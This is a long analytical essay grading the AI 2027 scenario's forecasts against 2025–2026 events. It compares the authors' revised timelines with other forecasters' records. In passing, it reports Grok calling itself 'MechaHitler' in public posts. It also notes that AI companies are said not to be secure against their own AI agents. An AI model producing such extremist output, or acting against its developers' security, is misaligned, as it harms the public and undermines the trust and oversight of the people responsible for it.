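The revenue figure follows from Lifland's remark that revenue and valuation averaged 80%. The entry for computing power leaves out a possible exception. The authors think no leading company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they are very unsure because companies say so little about their training runs.

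The time horizon has two values because the authors misdrew the curve on the graph they originally shared. METR's results were slightly ahead of a corrected run of the authors' April 2025 model, but progress was a third slower than the original graph showed. The published graph should count for the track record, since a forecaster shouldn't get credit for a curve that nobody saw. The corrected curve is better for judging the model itself.

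The uplift grade needs even more care. In the discussion at Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo objected to reading it as meaning that progress had been only 17% as fast as expected. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, partly because of a METR trial that came out after the scenario. Suppose a story has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.4 over some months, and the forecasters later decide that it rose from 1.0 to 1.2. The rise is as large as predicted, but uplift has only just reached the story's starting point, so the multiplier is zero. Lifland added confusion in the same discussion by writing that progress was "17% slower", which would make the multiplier 0.83. He also called the number low, which only makes sense if it was 0.17.

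AI 2027 starts from a level of uplift that its authors no longer believe in. This is a real error about the quantity that drives the plot, though Kokotajlo is right that the slope matters as well as the level. Uplift is also the hardest quantity on the list to observe. Lifland calls his figure an educated guess, and the AI Futures Project, replying to readers of the grading, wished for better estimates and said that the grade was "arguably" too harsh.

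In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and the averaging. It used 75% in its own projections. Part of the rise from 65% came from changes to the list of predictions, not from faster progress. The project had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench, and the computing-power predictions for late 2025. It had also split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal AI systems.

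They said their biggest error was on public salience, meaning how much ordinary people care about AI. The survey they used showed no increase. AI seems to them much more prominent than a year earlier, so they now wonder whether they picked the wrong survey. They may be right, but a resolution criterion is of little use if forecasters abandon it when the result goes against them.

### From a pace to a date

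In AI 2027, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills the year 2027. It therefore starts about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after. At 65% of the pace, those intervals become 21/0.65 = 32 months and 33/0.65 = 51 months, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029, as the authors say. The same calculation for the other averages gives quite different dates:

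| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest category average, February | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure, February | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | Figure used in August | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of single predictions, February | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.90 | Top of the August range | March 2027 | April 2028 |

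All of this assumes that events keep a constant pace relative to the scenario. Progress can still accelerate under this assumption, because a stretched version of an accelerating scenario also accelerates. But everything in the scenario would have to run late in the same proportion, and the February grades already showed revenue running early and uplift running very late.

The authors didn't fully believe the assumption either, because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow. When they corrected for this with their newer model, the predicted takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

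A larger problem is that the grades cover nine months of fairly ordinary progress, but the authors used them to date a different kind of event. One reader of Second Thoughts described AI 2027 as two stories, one in which things carry on normally until early 2027 and another in which AI then leaps ahead. Events could closely match the first story without the second ever happening. The blog argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. Kokotajlo replied that revenue, which was doing well, is closely related to what AI can do in the real world. Revenue is fair evidence of usefulness, but the takeoff in AI 2027 happens because AI speeds up AI research, and a company could earn a great deal from customer service and coding tools without that happening.

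Later events count against the idea of a constant pace, though in the direction that favours the scenario. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI's acceleration of AI progress was five months ahead of AI 2027. That would mean 24 months of the scenario's progress had taken 19 months, a pace of about 1.26. In February the grade for uplift had been 0.17. The two measures are not identical, and the November estimate depends on contested evidence. But if it is even roughly right, anyone who had stretched the scenario's whole timeline by the February figure would have been badly wrong about its most important variable within nine months.

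### Grading the descriptions

The authors also commented on each passage of the scenario that describes 2025 and concluded that most were on pace. Some of the comments cite evidence. The scenario predicted that computer-using agents would be advertised as personal assistants but struggle to find many users. The AI Futures Project points to ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip. Few people took it up. The project also cites Claude Code, which was bringing Anthropic $500 million a year by September, as evidence for the prediction that coding agents would begin to change programming. It concedes that people didn't give agents much work through Slack or Teams, although the scenario had imagined they would.

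Other passages were almost certain to be correct. The scenario describes companies training a model to predict text, then training it to follow instructions, and writing a document of rules for its behaviour. The authors admit that this was already true when they published and call it an easy prediction. Counting such background as correct makes the forecast's record look better than it should. Spicer's difficulty marks for the 2021 essay were crude, but they did give less credit for stating what everybody knew.

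The most awkward case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts in July 2025. AI 2027 had predicted that by late 2025 incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die, would have stopped. A footnote limited the claim to behaviour that users hadn't encouraged. Users had provoked some of Grok's behaviour but not all of it, and its authors call the episode a "potential counterexample" without reaching a verdict. The footnote was in the scenario from the beginning, so it wasn't an excuse invented afterwards, but it didn't cover mixed cases like this one, which was the first serious test of the claim.

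Readers found problems that the authors had missed. One pointed out that the scenario's leading company uses its new model, Agent-1, internally well before the public gets anything comparable, whereas real customers seemed to wait only about a month. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. The same reader gave a B or B-minus to the claim that companies update their models "frequently", because the scenario doesn't specify how often. Another objected to the verdict that bioweapon capabilities were on track. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards, and OpenAI had said only that it expected future models to reach its "High" level. Neither company had shown that its models could guide a novice through the whole process of making a weapon.

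Another reader pointed out that on the authors' own graph, an AI at Agent-1's level has an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work, which no real system had at the end of 2025. Yet the passages about Agent-1 were graded as mostly correct. Both can be true, because those passages describe what kind of system it is (good at research tasks, useful to hackers, inclined to flatter) and leave out how long a task it can finish. Descriptions are easier to match than quantities, which also explains how most descriptions could be on pace when the numbers were at 65% of that pace.

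Some events differed from the story. AI 2027 put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but its authors now think the real lead was zero to two months. The scenario's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", has the Chinese Communist Party merge the country's AI projects and give them priority for computing power. In August the AI Futures Project judged that this had not happened. A pace multiplier handles such misses badly, because in 2026 it is impossible to tell whether China will consolidate its companies later than predicted, in 2028 for example, or never.

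In the August review, the authors judged their predictions for the rest of 2026 more favourably. They call their early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very close to events. They think the scenario's estimate of China's share of computing power, 12%, is still reasonable, and they put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones, compared with six in the scenario. The scenario's fictional company also had good enough security to stop organised cybercriminals and disgruntled employees. The authors doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level, since neither is yet secure against its own AI agents.

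### What others found

People outside the project have mostly judged the early part of the scenario to be somewhat closer to schedule than its authors did. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a post from autumn 2025, found nearly every prediction for August 2025 essentially fulfilled by the end of September, and described the delay as weeks rather than months. Even a one-month delay is significant this early, because taking five months to cover the scenario's first four is a pace of 0.8, which would move the start of the takeoff from January 2027 to the middle of that year.

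In comments on the February grading, one reader put his own estimate at 75 to 80%, and another was surprised by the 65% because he had felt that reality was only a little slower than the forecast. A third posted an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which gave 70%, with a range of 60 to 80%. These are impressions, and none was formed blind to the authors' number. The GPT-5.4 Pro answer did include a useful point about SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had by then stopped treating as a good measure of the best coding models because some of its tests were flawed and models had seen solutions during training. Flawed tests can lower scores and leaked solutions can raise them, so one of the worst grades on the list is based on weak evidence.

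### The numbers for 2026

In February the authors named some numbers they would watch during 2026. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion that year, and AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast.

Revenue was ahead of the scenario in the spring, and Lifland said on the blog Second Thoughts that the gap had grown since the grading. The blog's author put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $60 billion, so the leading company alone was still some way short of $55 billion.

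Valuation is less certain, partly because the stated target has changed. The February post gives $2.5 trillion, but Lifland later noted at Second Thoughts that the scenario seems to show $3 trillion for December 2026. He judged valuations to be about on trend in the spring, when the scenario's figure was $1 trillion. He based this on private trading in the companies' shares and on news that Anthropic was raising money at a $900 billion valuation. A reader who preferred official figures expected the leading company to end the year at about $2 trillion. Lifland found that estimate reasonable, and it would fall short of both targets.

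The time horizon forecast has a similar problem. The authors' original model, run at the scenario's speed, gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while their newer model gives about a year. A reader asked which was the prediction. The first is the better candidate because it comes from the model behind the scenario. The authors also warned that METR would find it harder to measure horizons as AI improved.

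The evidence on uplift is the most important and the most disputed. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and METR published their report on 5 November 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derive from this an acceleration due to AI of 1.7 times, which is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). Applying the same 80% to METR's range gives roughly 1.2 to 2.4 times.

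METR's figure of 1.7 puts reality ahead of the scenario, even though the scenario has 1.9 by the end of the year, because the two numbers measure different things. The scenario's figure is for software research, while METR's is for AI progress as a whole, part of which comes from buying more chips. If software research accounts for half of all progress, speeding it up 1.9 times speeds up overall progress only 1.45 times.

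Outsiders can check very little of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* points out that METR's estimate also relies on Anthropic's private index of AI capability instead of the better-known public one. About a week later, OpenAI published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. The scenario's prediction is about the leading company, so whether it has come true may depend on which company is leading. For now it is reasonable to think that AI has sped up research at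 Anthropic by some amount, but it is much too early to conclude that the 1.9 figure is right.

Even good numbers for December will not settle the main question of whether a takeoff will begin in 2027. AI 2027's authors wrote in February that it would probably still be difficult to be highly confident either way by the end of 2026.

### The authors' changing dates

A forecaster's revisions are also evidence because they show how tightly the reasoning constrains the dates. The forecasters behind AI 2027 have moved their dates later and then earlier again. Their milestones have changed too. The automated coder is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder, and the newest milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is harder than either. It arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

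| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

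Lifland's figure for April 2026 comes from an article on the news site AI Productivity, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The AI Futures Project itself wrote that his forecast had moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's.

The first revision came in May 2025, within weeks of publication. Lifland changed the model in response to feedback, which lengthened his timelines "noticeably but not greatly", according to a note he and Jurkovic added to the forecast. A larger change came in December with a new model, whose date for the superhuman coder differed from the old model's by five years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes only about 0.6 of a year of that difference to slower growth in measured time horizons. Nearly all the rest came from changes to the model and its assumptions, made after the authors found mistakes in their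 reasoning. The most important change was to assume a smaller speedup from AI before it fully automates coding.

Newspapers reported the new dates as a retreat. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article based on one in the Guardian, said that the expert had changed his mind and that autonomous coding would come in the early 2030s rather than 2027. This treats 2027, the old forecast's modal year, as its median. But Kokotajlo did write at the time that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario.

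In December, Kokotajlo's intuition was that events would follow AI 2027 with a delay of a year or two, while the newer model gave later dates. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model, though he noted that he had written the 2021 essay almost entirely by intuition. Lifland was pleased that he had set his 2025 median more than a year later than the old model's output to allow for unknown errors. Less than a year later, both men were again forecasting 2027, and Kokotajlo's intuition and the old model's early dates looked better than they had in December.

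By the August update, the authors had added two ways of dating the automated coder, alongside their earlier method based on time horizons. One extrapolated coding uplift and the other company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck by the agreement, and the team said it felt "somewhat more confident". In a footnote, the AI Futures Project said the authors might have leaned towards their existing views when choosing the inputs, and disclosed that Lifland had seen results from a simplified uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

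Less than three months later, the METR report appeared. Even the most aggressive version of the team's model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold or greater acceleration by November 2026. The authors now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down, and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028. So the agreement between three methods in August had not made the dates robust. The methods had the same authors and relied on the same model of how AI speeds up research, which the METR report called into question.

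The November post again lists several methods that mostly agree. Extending the recent rate of progress gives mid to late 2027, extending Anthropic's own figures for automated work gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also take their old model and keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, which gives a median of February 2027. That median rests on a small fraction of the runs, because the model had almost ruled out what METR observed. Most of the methods also rely on data from one company. The authors say they published quickly and might have made errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

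In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the authors moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many people were reacting late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months and people should have believed them before three people from METR confirmed it. If he is right, the authors' August forecast was already out of date when they published it.

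### A test for excessive revision

Mowshowitz's complaint relies on the principle that if you expect new evidence to raise your probability estimate, you should raise it now. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each of them is. Kokotajlo came close to breaking this rule in December 2025, when he wrote that private information pushed him towards shorter timelines and that he expected to move his forecast earlier when he revisited it in one to three months. He then did move it earlier. Perhaps he was waiting until he could discuss the information, but on its face he should have changed the forecast in December.

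The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derive a test from this principle in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the uncertainty about it is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p over all revisions. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

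To prove the result for one revision, let p be the old probability and q the new one. Since q equals p on average, the expected value of (q − p)² is the expected value of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is p − p² minus the expected value of q − q², which simplifies to the same quantity for the same reason. Adding up the revisions extends the result to a whole series.

Under the equation, people should change their minds only as much as they learn. Someone who swings back and forth but ends up no more certain is probably reacting to noise, while someone who learns a great deal but hardly changes their mind along the way was probably too slow to react.

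A hypothetical forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.30, drops it to 0.10 and then raises it to 0.25. The movement is 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.0625. Uncertainty falls from 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 to 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, a reduction of 0.0225. The movement is nearly three times what the reduction in uncertainty would justify.

That is less damning than it looks, because the equation holds only on average. Suppose a rational forecaster at 0.30 is waiting for a report that will move her to either 0.10 or 0.50 with equal probability. The movement is 0.04 in both cases. Her uncertainty falls by 0.12 if the report takes her to 0.10 and rises by 0.04 if it takes her to 0.50. The average fall is 0.04, as the test requires, but half the time she will have moved and become less certain. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its own uncertainty should go down on average over the coming year, "or else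 we're messing something up", but that it could easily go up.

An unfinished series is even harder to judge. If the event in the invented example doesn't happen, the last step to zero brings total movement to 0.125, well below the total reduction of 0.21, and the forecaster who seemed too jumpy now seems too sluggish. If the event happens, total movement is 0.625 and the forecaster looks far too jumpy. Researchers who use the test therefore need many series, ideally about unrelated events. AI 2027 bases its separate forecasts on the same reports and the same model, so they count for little more than one series.

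The test also needs the probability of a single, fixed event, but the authors' headline forecasts have mostly been median dates. The rule that today's value should equal the expected future value doesn't apply to medians, which a rational forecaster can sometimes expect to move. The milestone has also changed twice. And the AI Futures Project admits that, until August, some of the authors were forecasting what would happen if nobody slowed AI down, while their published material implied that they had allowed for a slowdown. A reversal from later to earlier dates isn't in itself a sign of irrationality, and revisions that always went the same way would be more suspicious. To make the test possible, the authors would have to publish, at every update, the probability of reaching the same milestone by the same date, under the same assumption about policy.

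## How other forecasters did on the same questions

Events in 2025 and 2026 moved at between 65 and 90% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. Whether that is a good result depends on how well other people forecast the same period. Several groups published forecasts, some on questions close to those the AI Futures Project later graded.

### The AI 2025 survey

In late 2024 the forecasting organisation Sage used its website AI Digest to ask people what AI would be like at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers with help from AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027. The 421 respondents came mostly through X and AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, though most of those had five years of it or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents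 already leaned towards the view of AI presented in AI 2027, so their answers are a poor guide to what a typical expert expected.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
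| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

AI 2027 covers several of the same subjects as the survey. The survey did better on SWE-bench Verified. From the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 reached in December 2024, the median forecaster expected a rise of 16.3 points over the year, and the actual rise was 9.2. AI 2027 forecast a rise of 13 points by mid-2025, and the actual rise was 2.5. AI 2027 did much better on revenue. It forecast $18 billion for the leading company alone, more than the survey's median for three companies combined, and the leading company reached about $20 billion. However, AI 2027 came out a few months after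 the survey and so had fresher figures. Both forecast far more growth in public concern than occurred.

An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the survey's error on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting figure included OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew about 4.8 times. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey, also underestimated revenue, with a forecast of $17 billion, and was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark. She notes that forecasters are usually accused of the opposite, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating usefulness.

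The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck. The median of forecasts made before o3 was around 30% too low and the median of those made afterwards was around 10% too high, so the errors offset each other when the forecasts were combined.

Some respondents gave 80% intervals as well as single numbers. These intervals contained the true value 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of the time for revenue, and the average over seven questions was 77%. These respondents were therefore overconfident mainly about revenue.

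The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. Those forecasts have a Brier score of (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but the result differs sharply from the benchmark results.

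Epoch AI then compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those with early dates predicted higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small difference could easily be chance. People who expect human-level AI later don't have to forecast low benchmark scores. Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Epoch AI attributes much of his disagreement with Lifland to their different views on how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI, so both could predict every score correctly and still disagree about when it will arrive.

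### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought some of them together with subject experts, 169 people in all, for a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by 2025. On AI, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

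| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Such rules suit rare events and quantities that change slowly, which were the subject of many of the questions. Still, the result fits Thane's suspicion that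 a forecaster could do well on AI by extrapolating in fairly basic ways.

The institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader added that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and 14% is about two. When the experts answered, the best models had solved one problem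 each and three different problems in total. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but the progress they expected to take four years, from 14% to 33%, amounts to about three more problems solved.

The panel had similar trouble forecasting METR's time horizon. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. The superforecasters were no longer the most cautious group. They expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028, and the experts in 2030.

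The same survey covered AGI, defined as AI that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks, in every such occupation, for at most five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date as 2050, *if* most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, a 50% chance of AGI corresponds to 62.5% of the conditional distribution (0.5/0.8). The experts put 50% of that distribution before 2050 and 75% before 2065, so the unconditional median falls in the late 2050s. Kokotajlo's median that spring was about three decades earlier, for a somewhat looser idea of AGI.

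One LEAP result can't serve as a baseline. The panel chose among scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. The question also asked what share of panellists would later pick each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report on this point after criticism from the blogger titotal, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

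### Todd's ranking

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared all these groups over the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. Todd is himself a LEAP panellist, and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility.

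For each indicator, Todd looks at how far the latest value has passed each group's prediction, without using a scoring formula. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July. AI 2027 predicted $38 billion for the leading company in September, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. Todd himself predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 94% in September.

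Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

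Todd's choice of deadlines makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. Many of the forecasts are for the end of 2026. In October, a forecast that the actual figure has already passed is certainly too low, but one that will prove too high can still look achievable. Todd admits that his own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for December may be too optimistic, but it can't be marked wrong yet. Underestimates and overestimates can't be counted fairly until the deadline. The same bias affects the early verdicts on LEAP.

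The indicators also overlap, since the same few models set the records in mathematics, programming and time horizons. Some of the figures are uncertain. Todd gives 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025, while the institute gives 33% for the hard problems, perhaps because they use different problem sets. Todd does include measures that moved less. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. They also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

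Todd, who is generous to the company leaders, says that what they predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months. That is a pace multiplier of 0.33 to 1, and the lower end is well below any overall figure for AI 2027.

### Company leaders and sceptics

Leaders' public statements about 2025 look worse when graded one at a time. Dario Amodei claimed in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Jessica Taylor marks as false in her yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which she marks as mostly false. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport discusses promises that AI agents would take over large parts of people's jobs that year. He reports that ChatGPT Agent once spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a property website.

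Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, while Todd found that nearly everyone underestimated it. They looked at different people. Taylor collected claims that people had volunteered, and she points out that people who make striking claims about next year tend to expect a lot from it. LEAP's panellists answer the questions put to them, whether or not they have anything striking to say.

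Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the best-known sceptic with a written record. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. These included that AGI would not arrive in 2025 and that no single system would solve more than four of ten tasks he had agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor independently marked the prediction about the tasks correct. But most of the 16 verdicts are Marcus's own, and some of the claims, such as agents being unreliable, leave a lot of room for a grader's judgement.

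Marcus's success is also little evidence that he is a better forecaster than Kokotajlo, because a prediction can only favour one of them if they disagreed about it. AI 2027 didn't predict AGI in 2025 either, and it depicted that year's agents bungling ordinary jobs.

Their disagreement is sharper for the end of 2027. Marcus predicts no AGI in 2026 or 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage on whether AI will be able to do eight of the ten tasks by then. Brundage stands to lose $20,000 for charity and Marcus $2,000, so Brundage needs at least a 91% chance of winning (20/22) for the bet to be fair to him. Early in 2025, the 54 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

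Taylor Lunt, a programmer, wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) as a direct reply to AI 2027. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will not outperform most coders or AI researchers, greatly speed up software projects, or make important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. He expects language models to stop improving because he thinks they are good at recall and step-by-step work but bad at making new connections. The mathematical results of autumn 2026, if they hold up, count against his prediction about breakthroughs. His other predictions provide a test that Marcus's 2025 list could not, because they contradict AI 2027's forecasts for the same date.

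### Too fast and too slow

AI 2027 can have been too fast while most panels were too slow, because actual progress fell between their forecasts. Suppose some measure of AI doubles three times in a year. If a scenario predicted four doublings, progress ran at 0.75 times the predicted pace, and the scenario's final figure is twice the true one. If a panel predicted one doubling, its figure is a quarter of the true one, so the scenario was closer even though it overshot.

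The two kinds of forecast also had different aims. A panel reports medians, which events should exceed about half the time. Alexander had suggested reading AI 2027 as a story with only a one-in-five chance that real events would move as fast. On that reading, the scenario was likely to be too fast, and a pace of 70 to 90% is a better result than expected. The panels' errors are harder to excuse, since events keep exceeding their medians.

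Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations from forecasting experts for why forecasts of AI progress were too low. Some think the misses amount to a single large error, because AI's abilities rise together, and that forecasters may be too high next time. Others suspect that AI is an exception to the usual pattern, in which forecasters who start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little beat people who reason from one big idea. On AI, people who relied on the idea that larger models keep improving have done better. The record somewhat favours the second explanation, because the panellists of late 2025 and spring 2026 knew about the earlier misses and could correct for them, yet their forecasts soon looked low again.

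None of this carries over automatically to claims about takeoff or catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks was close to zero, so nobody can use the tournament scores to choose between high and low risk estimates.

A forecaster can also be right about what AI will be able to do but wrong about what it will change. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that those who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, predicted in 2016 that radiology would no longer be a profession within five years. Computers did get good at reading scans. But as he explains in an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), an opinion piece against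 AI regulation, cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients.

The lack of economic upheaval by late 2026 is weak evidence for or against AI 2027, because the scenario puts its upheaval in 2027. Revenue is the one measure of real-world use that the survey, the superforecasters and AI 2027 all underestimated, though it is only indirect evidence about a takeoff.

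### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and one with no stake in the argument could be a useful check on scenario authors. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and AI systems about future events. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions for the first time.

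The institute adds that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate their accuracy from those results. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes this 2024 baseline. It points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research shows that they do better in teams, and that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objections are sound. A reader of *How well can large language models predict the future* thought the benchmark was instead unfair to the model, because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, and crowds are usually more accurate than their individual members.

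Metaculus, a forecasting site, has found a larger gap. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of its analyses, reports that a team of its professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one result could be due to chance. The professionals still led individual systems in May 2026. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale and the top professionals 36. By the autumn, Alexander judged that AI had caught up on ordinary questions. He is probably right about questions that resolve within weeks or months.

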